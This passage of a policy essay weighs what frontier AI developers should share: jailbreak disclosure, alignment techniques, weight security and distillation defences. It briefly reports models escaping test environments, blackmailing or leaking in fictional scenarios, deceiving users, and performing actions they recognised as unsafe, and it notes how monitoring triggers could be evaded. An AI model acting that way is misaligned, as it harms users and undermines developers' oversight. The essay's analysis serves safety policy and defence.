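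The warning could also leak to attackers on the day the company sends it. The other four companies are then exposed from day 15 to day 30, again for 60 days in total, so the harm happens earlier but doesn't increase. But if attackers would never have found the weakness themselves, the warning has caused all 60 days of exposure. Leaks therefore do the most harm when a trick is obscure, and sharing is least risky for tricks that amateurs are likely to discover.

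### Delayed disclosure

Software companies have long dealt with this problem through *coordinated disclosure*. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and sets a date for publication, often 90 days away. This gives the maker time to prepare a fix and a reason not to put it off.

The same procedure can work for AI models with some changes. The finder has to record the exact model, its instructions and its filters. They also have to record how often the attack succeeds, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. After the developer retrains the model or adjusts a filter, the finder should try reworded versions of the attack, since the fix may block only the original wording. The public report can then describe the type of weakness and leave out the prompt that worked.

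In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged evaluation results before publishing them, mainly to prevent misunderstandings. Anthropic removed the names of weapons and the steps for making them from its examples. OpenAI published some successful prompts in full, but on milder subjects such as faking a restaurant's hygiene records.

Deciding whom to warn is harder. Nobody knows which models a jailbreak works on until someone tries it on them, whereas a software flaw usually affects a known list of products. Warning every developer makes a leak more likely, but warning only a few leaves the others exposed. The Frontier Model Forum can pass a warning to the companies in its pilot, and a government institute could reach others, such as Mistral. UK AISI already looks for weak safeguards before and after release and works with companies to strengthen them, according to the UK government's *AI Security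 Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

The table's "low" rating for downside is right for red-teaming methods such as whom to recruit, which dangers to cover and how to score the answers, because these give attackers little that they don't already have. An automated tool that invents jailbreaks needs more care, because attackers could use it equally well. For findings, "low" is right only once the affected companies have fixed the weakness, or when the description is too general to copy. Until the weakness is fixed, a working prompt that gets weapons advice from a model is dangerous to share, and a company should send it only to people who need it to make the repair.

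Delaying publication of an attack prompt helps least with open models, which Gray Swan found generally more vulnerable to prompt injection than closed ones. Their developers can release a corrected version but can't recall the old one, so publishing the prompt never becomes safe. Developers of open models therefore gain the most from warnings before release, but most channels for such warnings don't include them.

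## Can alignment techniques be shared without speeding up capabilities or the race?

Training a model to resist jailbreaks is an alignment technique, and a developer that doesn't know how to do it gets limited use from a warning about a jailbreak. The 2024 table rates alignment techniques as hard to carry out, and sharing them as high in both benefit and downside. Its author worries mainly that safety is hard to separate from capabilities. The techniques seem hard even for a company that shares nothing, since companies with large alignment teams still had models escape from test environments in 2026. Sharing them has a high benefit because evaluations can reveal that a model deceives its users, and security can keep thieves from copying it, but only changing the model can stop the deception.

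Sharing alignment techniques could backfire in two main ways. The first is *capability spillover*, where a technique meant for safety also makes a rival's model more capable or more commercially valuable. The second is *risk compensation*, where a rival takes more risks because the technique has made its models safer, by releasing more powerful models or releasing them sooner.

### Training on human feedback

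Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known case of alignment research spilling over into capabilities. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it as a way to teach a system goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. For example, most people can tell which of two answers is more polite, even though few could define politeness in code.

Five years later, the method proved commercially valuable. Language models of the time mostly continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI used human feedback to train models called InstructGPT. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked,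 though it contained no more knowledge than the larger one. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay about why companies keep safety work to themselves, treats the method as a grey area. Its inventors meant it for alignment, but it made chatbots possible, and chatbots brought in money and encouraged more work on capabilities. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors, argued in a 2023 review that companies could have got much of the commercial benefit from simpler methods, such as training on examples of good answers. He has an interest in the question, but his argument is plausible. If he is right, secrecy would have delayed chatbots only slightly, and other companies would have built theirs with cruder ways of teaching models what to refuse.

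### How far safety scores track capability

One way to study the overlap is to check whether the models that do well on safety tests are simply the more capable ones. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
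2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation.

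In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Winning users' votes against other models (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
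| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the average correlation between the tests of general ability was about 0.68. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, get a higher TruthfulQA score and advertise it as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

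The rows on preferred answers and users' votes help explain what happened with human feedback. People tend to prefer intelligent answers, so training a model to please them partly trains it to be more capable. The negative correlations are more encouraging for anyone who wants to share techniques. More capable models were more sycophantic, so a technique that reduces sycophancy probably does something that extra capability would not.

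However, these correlations compare different models and don't show what a technique does to any one model. A method that reduces sycophancy might also improve reasoning. To check, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and test both. Suppose two techniques each cut successful jailbreaks from 30% to 10%, but the first leaves the model's score on general tests at 60 while the second raises it to 66. The developer can share the first much more freely. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about which research is "really" about safety were a poor guide to the correlations, which is a good reason to run this test instead of relying on a technique's name.

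Later studies suggest that a safety score can be hard to interpret even when researchers know how it relates to capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether each is unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model judged safe correlated at only 0.16. The same test can therefore seem to measure capability or something quite different, depending on how it is scored. On the test's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

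Wang and colleagues also put the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. These figures are rough, because the researchers ran about 20 models once each. Two of the safety tests seemed to trade off against each other among seven models, but the trade-off disappeared when the researchers looked at 18.

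A study of 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), found that models' rankings agreed fairly consistently across capability benchmarks with the same label, but not across safety benchmarks with the same label. Safety benchmarks can disagree without being bad, since a concept such as fairness may have several parts. But if two developers each share a technique that improves "safety", they may mean different things by the word.

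There is also some evidence that an agent can be capable without behaving well. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, in several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and did it anyway. To fix this, a developer has to change how a model acts on what it already knows, which needn't make the model more capable. The review also mentions early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack in some ways and misbehave more on their own.

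Spillover can therefore cancel part of a technique's benefit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one could judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker 2019 model, only because GPT-5 is capable enough to help design a weapon.

### Which techniques spill over most

Alignment techniques range from training recipes to published lists of principles, and they differ a lot in what a rival could gain from them. The ratings below are judgements. Ren and colleagues didn't study transparency or the detection of unusual behaviour, so the ratings for interpretability and monitoring are based only on argument.

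| Technique | What a rival could gain besides safety | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| General training methods, such as learning from human feedback | A model that follows instructions better and sells better | High |
| Scalable oversight: ways to supervise models on work that people can't easily check | Better training on hard tasks such as mathematics | High |
| Interpretability: the study of how a model works inside | Ideas for more efficient models | Low to moderate, but uncertain |
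| Narrow training, such as refusing weapons questions or removing dangerous knowledge | Very little | Low |
| Monitoring of a model's actions and reasoning | Confidence to use more powerful agents | Low |
| Published guidelines on how a model should behave | Ideas for product design | Low |

The high rating for scalable oversight is the least obvious. Scalable oversight is meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable than they are, for example by having one AI point out mistakes in another's work. But giving a model reliable feedback on a difficult proof also trains it to write better proofs. Models' scores on two datasets commonly used in scalable oversight experiments had correlations of 0.78 and 0.89 with general capability. Ren and colleagues add that people increasingly used the term for work that simply improved performance in mathematics.

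Interpretability is harder to judge. A researcher who learns how a model stores facts might use this to detect lies, or to build a smaller model that stores the same facts. Lie detection is more common in published work, but a company that discovered how to build the smaller model might have good reasons not to publish the method.

Sharing monitoring methods has a different downside. If a developer describes exactly which actions trigger an alarm, an attacker can avoid those actions, and so can a future model trained on the description. Developers can share the general design and keep the triggers private, much as they do with test questions.

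The table's "high" rating for downside is therefore reasonable for general training methods and scalable oversight, but too pessimistic for narrow training and published guidelines. The techniques that are safest to share may also be less valuable. For example, a rival can read another company's principles and still not know how to train a model that follows them.

### What developers publish and what they withhold

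In January 2026, Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains how they should behave and why. The company uses it in training. OpenAI published a revised version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October. Rivals can copy the principles in these detailed documents, and outsiders can compare them with what the models do.

But published papers don't show what safety research companies keep internal. *On closed-door AI safety research* gathers accounts from current and former employees, which conflict in places. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its work relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. The Financial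 Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication. Two Anthropic researchers said their company generally favoured publishing safety work, but weighed its usefulness against the effort or commercial cost.

These are a few people's recollections, some of them from 2023, and they can't show how much safety research companies withhold today. The essay is confident that companies withhold some of it but much less certain about their reasons. Some reasons are harmless. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and many improvements are too small to deserve one. Others are commercial:

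- A company may want to be the only one that can offer customers a reliable model.
- It may expect stricter laws and want a head start in complying with them.
- It may have found a technique that works but costs too much, and fear criticism for not using it.
- It may not want to publicise a problem that it can't yet solve.

The main argument against secrecy is that a company may release a dangerous model that a competitor already knew how to make safer. Secrecy also wastes effort, because several companies may solve the same problem separately while academics guess which problems are still open. The essay concedes that secrecy has some advantages. For example, a company that has to build its own safety team may understand its methods better than one that copies them.

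Companies also have good reasons to withhold some work, including spillover, but outsiders can't easily tell these from commercial reasons. A technique that makes models much more useful is both risky to publish and profitable to keep secret, so a company can truthfully cite the risk while mainly protecting its profits. The essay suggests letting outside auditors see the unpublished research under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI could in principle review it, though their agreed tasks concern models and monitoring.

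A more speculative reason for secrecy is that models learn from what people write about them. A model trained on many descriptions of AI systems deceiving their developers may become more likely to do the same. The researcher Alex Turner suggests filtering such text out of the training data and doubts that silence from researchers would make much difference.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

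Spillover matters more if developers are racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the probability that it does is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

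Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which runs from 0 (a rival's success is as good as its own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own.

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2, and enmity is 1. One team has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2. If each knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

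If both capabilities become public, the weaker team would drop every precaution if that let it win, so the stronger team can't raise its safety level above its lead of 0.3 without risking a loss. The chance of disaster rises to 70%. But the same knowledge can also reduce the danger. If the capabilities are 1.9 and 0.5, the leader learns that it can't lose and takes every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls from 5% to zero.

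Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge never makes the race safer than complete ignorance does. Reducing enmity makes the race safer, and reducing the number of teams usually does too. Complete ignorance isn't realistic for companies that test their models constantly, so the last two columns are more relevant. Public knowledge isn't always more dangerous than private knowledge, and can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

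In this game, the dangerous knowledge is how capable rivals' models are, and a paper on an alignment technique reveals this only indirectly, as test results do. A developer that demonstrates a technique on its newest model shows rivals how good that model is, but it can reveal less by using an older one.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the team with the higher score is certain to win, and makes it only more likely to win. The strength of this advantage is called *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and over 99% if it is 50. Teams have a strong reason to give up safety for a small lead when that lead guarantees victory, but little reason to when luck matters more.

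This partly reverses the earlier finding. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause a disaster too, because each team's precautions then protect it less.

Several frontier developers sell models of similar quality, and falling a few months behind hasn't put any of the leading ones out of business, so decisiveness looks fairly low. But companies may behave as if it were high if they believe the first to build a much more powerful system will stay ahead permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues also wrote about countries that develop weapons, so their results may not carry over to companies that answer to shareholders, courts and customers.

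### When better safety leads to bolder releases

Risk compensation can outweigh the benefit of a shared safety technique even if the technique doesn't make models more capable. Suppose each new release of a frontier model has a 4% chance of causing a disaster, and developers make two releases a year in total. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%. One developer then shares a technique that halves the risk of each release to 2%. The yearly risk falls to 4% if developers still make two releases, returns to about 7.8% if they make four, and rises to 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, if they feel safe enough to make five.

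Anyone who blames the technique for a rise in risk has to show that it caused the extra releases. If competition would have led to five releases anyway, the yearly risk without the technique would have been 18.5%, so the technique almost halved it.

Developers can also respond by making each model more powerful. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Trager and four colleagues in which developers trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets them build an equally powerful system with less risk, or a more powerful one with the same risk. If they compete hard enough, the added performance may cancel out the whole safety gain.

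A simple invented formula shows how a better safety technique could fail to reduce risk. Suppose a company chooses capability C, the available safety technique has quality S, and the chance of disaster is C/S. If the company wants to maximise C × (1 − C/S), it will choose C = S/2. The chance of disaster is then 50% however good the technique is, because C rises in proportion to S. The 50% figure comes from the formula and isn't an estimate of real risk.

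Now suppose nobody knows how to build anything more capable than C = 3. If S rises from 4 to 6, the company raises C from 2 to 3 and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If S then rises to 10, the company can't raise C any further, so the chance of disaster falls to 30%. Modeling Cooperation finds a similar pattern, in which small safety advances may not reduce risk, but further advances do once companies reach the limit of what they can build.

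A shared technique may do the most good among careless developers, because they are already building the most powerful models they can, whereas a careful developer that has been holding back may respond by holding back less. Four leading companies have weakened or dropped their promises to pause, which suggests that fear of disaster restrains them less than they once said it would. If so, they have less room to offset the safety gain by building more powerful models. But a technique that also makes models more capable raises the limit on what developers can build, which creates new room for risk.

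Compensation is usually only partial. Modeling Cooperation notes that people with seatbelts and bicycle helmets may take more risks, but that this normally reduces the benefit of the equipment without eliminating it. Competition could make the effect larger in AI, but Modeling Cooperation still thinks a safety advance is highly unlikely to raise total risk in practice. The example with five releases therefore shows what could happen rather than what to expect.

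### How defenders of openness reply

Defenders of sharing can object that race models leave out much of its benefit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, giving up one unit of safety always gains one unit of performance. A better technique lets developers get the same safety while giving up less performance. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) argues that companies are less tempted to skip precautions when they are cheaper and easier. It also argues that companies are more likely to take precautions if they trust their competitors to do the same, and recommends joint research as one way to build that trust.

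In the race between the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, suppose the leader invents a technique that halves the performance lost to safety. The leader can now reach a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. If the leader shares the technique and it doesn't make the weaker team more capable, the chance stays at 40%. But if the technique also raises the weaker team's capability by 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader can reach a safety level of only 0.2 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

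So in this game, sharing with the weaker team brings no benefit and may do harm, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In reality, trailing companies also release models, which can also give weapons advice or escape from a test. A technique that makes these models safer helps the public even if their developers never catch up. The case for sharing with trailing companies is stronger when their models are more dangerous.

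The game also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and choose it deliberately, but developers often don't know. A company may release a sycophantic or deceptive model because it didn't notice the problem or didn't know how to fix it, and a published technique can help with both. Sharing research on a model's hidden faults may even make a company more cautious, if it shows that the company had underestimated the danger.

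A company that receives a better training method will naturally use it to improve its product, so defenders of sharing are less convincing when they assume that rivals will use a shared technique only for safety. Helping a weaker rival catch up may also change how the rival behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studied when countries start using risky technologies. It found that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one isn't very capable, the weaker one won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In such a race, spillover could remove the main thing keeping the weaker rival from using the technology.

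The leader could ask for something in return for sharing. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the weaker side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both sides have reason to keep the bargain without anyone to enforce it. Similarly, a frontier developer might share a strong alignment technique with a company that agrees not to build a particularly dangerous kind of system. Such a deal would resemble an agreement to slow development, so it could cause problems under competition law.

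## Should developers share how they protect their models from theft?

A developer can choose which rivals learn its alignment techniques only if nobody steals those techniques first. The 2024 table rates information security as hard to carry out and high in benefit. It rates the downside of sharing as low, but the draft's summary lists security among the riskier practices to share. The risk is low for some kinds of security information and higher for others.

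### What a thief could take

The model weights are the most valuable single target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per 750 words. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost and can use the model with nobody monitoring how they use it.

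Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. Weights fill terabytes, so a company can look for unusually large transfers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a method may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation. Its main recommendation is to divide methods into compartments so that few people know all of them.

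Test results need protection too, because they can include working jailbreaks and the scores of unreleased models.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a flaw in software that the company hasn't updated |
| Stealing credentials | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
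| Undermining access control | Using a hidden backdoor in the login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | Tampering with the machine-learning software that the company uses |
| Reaching protected data or networks | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | Breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment before the company buys it |
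| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee |

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods on real systems, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give someone full remote control of a computer. Spending more on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief may need only one way in.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should stop:

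| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, commercial security products, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
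| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, safeguards equal to those for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

The cost rises steeply with each level. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

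SL4's limit on how fast data can leave the hardware shows why the higher levels are contentious. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second. Copying them would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But sending a million customers 200 bytes of text a second each requires 200 megabytes a second, and at that speed a thief could copy the weights in under three hours. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

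The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore based on informed opinion, and nobody has shown that they work.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Developers don't publicly state their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly security level 3 (SL3), which would stop criminals but not a determined state.

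Even this assessment may be too generous. The article describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but RAND lists suppliers with access among the routes attackers could use to steal weights.

The "hard" rating is therefore right for SL3 and above, though the reason given for it is wrong. SL1 is fairly easy because a company can buy most of it.

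A benefit rating of "High" is right if the model is dangerous and its developer keeps the weights private. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding its own copy protects nobody. Companies may also spend too little on security, because a theft can harm many people who aren't their customers. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem.

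### Four layers of security information

The contradiction over the downside disappears once security information is split into four layers:

| Layer | Example | Who should receive it | Downside of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General standards | Advice to keep weights only on servers | Everyone | Low |
| Threat indicators | An attacker's network addresses and payment cards | Other developers, cloud providers, authorities | Low, if the attacker doesn't find out |
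| Details of one company's defences | The size of transfer that sets off an alarm | Staff who need it, vetted auditors | High |
| Unpatched weaknesses | A flaw in login software that has no fix yet | Whoever can fix it, then its users | High until users install the fix |

*General standards* reveal little to attackers, who already expect a company to encrypt its weights. Smaller developers can copy published standards, and governments can use them to compare companies. RAND warns that without a common standard, companies can reach very different conclusions about what good security requires. Suppliers are also more likely to build special hardware if many customers want the same thing. A first version of a public *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists.

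*Threat indicators* are more useful when developers combine them. Suppose each of three developers investigates anyone who sends it more than 1,000 suspicious requests a day. An attacker who sends 600 to each stays below all three limits, but the developers would see 1,800 if they combined their counts. They have to share indicators quickly and privately, because an attacker who learns which accounts they have spotted will open new ones.

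Details of a company's defences can help an attacker get past them. If an alarm sounds when someone copies 10 gigabytes, a thief who knows this can copy 9 at a time. RAND's SL4 measures include treating details of the system that protects model weights as sensitive. Other developers rarely need these details, because an auditor such as METR can pass on the general lesson without revealing them.

*Unpatched weaknesses* are the most dangerous layer to share, since an attacker can use them immediately. A weakness can also stay dangerous after a fix is released. RAND describes ransomware that exploited flaws from 2010–2012 on computers whose owners still hadn't updated them in 2015–2018. But complete secrecy isn't safe either, because the software's maintainers can't repair a flaw they don't know about.

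The table's "low" thus fits the first two layers, and the summary's warning fits the last two.

### Gold Eagle

The US government has set up a channel for the fourth layer. President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities in June 2026, and the government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, which should help federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies fix flaws that advanced AI models discover, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

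AI can find software flaws faster than people can repair them. If five companies scan the same free software, the volunteers who maintain it may receive the same report five times. Gold Eagle is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, confirm which flaws are real, rank them and coordinate the repairs. It had already begun accepting reports when the White House (2026) announced it, but the announcement includes no count of flaws fixed.

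A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for hackers. The director of the National Security Agency helps run the clearinghouse, according to the law firm Steptoe. The agency spies on foreign systems and defends American ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay open. Gold Eagle covers software and networks, so it could help a developer whose servers run a flawed program, but it doesn't obviously cover jailbreaks.

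Fixing security weaknesses is becoming more urgent because attackers use AI too. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that suspected state groups and criminals had used Claude in hacking operations over the previous six months. If AI mainly makes familiar kinds of attack faster and cheaper, spreading general security standards may help more than exchanging secrets.

### The distillation exchange

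Some companies copy a model without stealing anything from its developer's servers. They use *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Distillation is common and often legitimate, since developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from *adversarial distillation*, in which someone copies a model without permission. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that defences protecting a model's weights don't stop distillation, because the copier never accesses the weights.

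American developers began to worry in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model called R1. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

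A single request in such a campaign can look harmless, like one that asks Claude to act as a data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of variations on the same request, identical timing across accounts and shared payment methods. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms, which helped Anthropic confirm who they were.

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging this kind of information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying, identify the people behind it and block them. But Hindustan Times reported that sharing was still limited because the companies weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. American competition authorities had said in 2014, however, that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information shouldn't raise antitrust concerns.

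The copying continued. Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American think tank SCSP. From early July, other operators tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the models through conversation and didn't break any encryption.

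Defences then improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut copiers' data harvest by around 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's internal tests, one kind of attack on hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI also shares signs of an attack with other model providers. Neither company has shown how much of its improvement came from sharing.

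Blocking direct requests may not be enough, because copiers can also buy conversations with the model from third parties, which is harder to stop (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

### Safety or market position?

The companies present the exchange as a safety measure. A copied model may gain the original's skills without its safeguards, so it might help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a pathogen when the original would refuse.

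The evidence for this is incomplete. Anthropic predicts that illicit copies are "unlikely" to keep the safeguards. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One saw the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries that users get. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested. Hiding a model's reasoning may therefore slow the spread of hacking skills, but probably won't stop it.

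The other reading is that the companies are protecting their market. US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person familiar with the findings. The campaigns that Anthropic described focused on coding, reasoning and tool use, the capabilities customers pay for. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the government to preserve access to open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models.

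The commercial harm is uncertain too. The counts of exchanges come from the companies themselves, and SCSP cautions that a shrinking gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that copying is shrinking it.

Profit alone could explain why developers share this information, but the safety benefit is still real. A better test of their motives would be whether they also warn each other about dangers that don't threaten their sales. For example, one developer might ban a customer who seeks help with a pathogen, and the customer might move to a rival. If the first developer warns the rival as readily as it would about someone copying models, then safety matters to it even without a commercial reward.

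### Why companies may take warnings and give none

A cheap copy of any American model can take customers from all three companies, so each gains when its rivals detect copying. A company has less reason to help its rivals with ordinary security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses a mathematical model of two firms to show how sharing security information can break down.

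Each firm spends money on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected losses. In the simplest version, information from the other firm replaces some of this spending. Suppose each firm wants protection worth $10 million, and sharing means passing on half the value of what it spends:

| Arrangement | Firm A spends | Firm B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
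| Both share half | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| Only B shares half | $5 million | $10 million |

Both firms get $10 million of protection in every row. Sharing saves each of them $3.3 million, but A saves another $1.7 million if it stops sharing while B continues. B then has the same reason to stop, so neither firm shares. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing centre.

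In other versions of the model, sharing can also change how safe the firms are. With one formula and a possible loss of $100 million, two firms that each share 75% cut their spending from $9 million to $4 million, yet the chance of a breach falls from 10% to 5%. With another formula, a firm's spending falls by about 8% and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. That firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk.

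That last result is more worrying for AI, because the model includes only the two firms' costs. If a developer saves money by accepting a slightly higher risk of theft, the public may bear most of the harm.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed sum, so that members benefit from helping each other. This would be hard to apply to stolen weights, since nobody can say what their theft would cost. The reciprocity rule that Kolt and colleagues proposed is simpler, but it only addresses members who fail to contribute. To stop members from cutting their own defences, an exchange could also require each one to maintain a minimum security standard, such as SL3, to receive the others' warnings.

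## Does reporting incidents to one another help, and what does it expose?

Unlike an attacker's network address, an incident report usually reveals something about the developer that shares it, such as a test that got out of control or an alarm that staff misjudged. The 2024 table rates incident reporting as medium in difficulty, moderate in benefit and high in downside. It gives two reasons: liability makes reporting harder, and reports may alert rivals to new capabilities. Events in July 2026 tested both.

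### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they meant the same thing. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates them:

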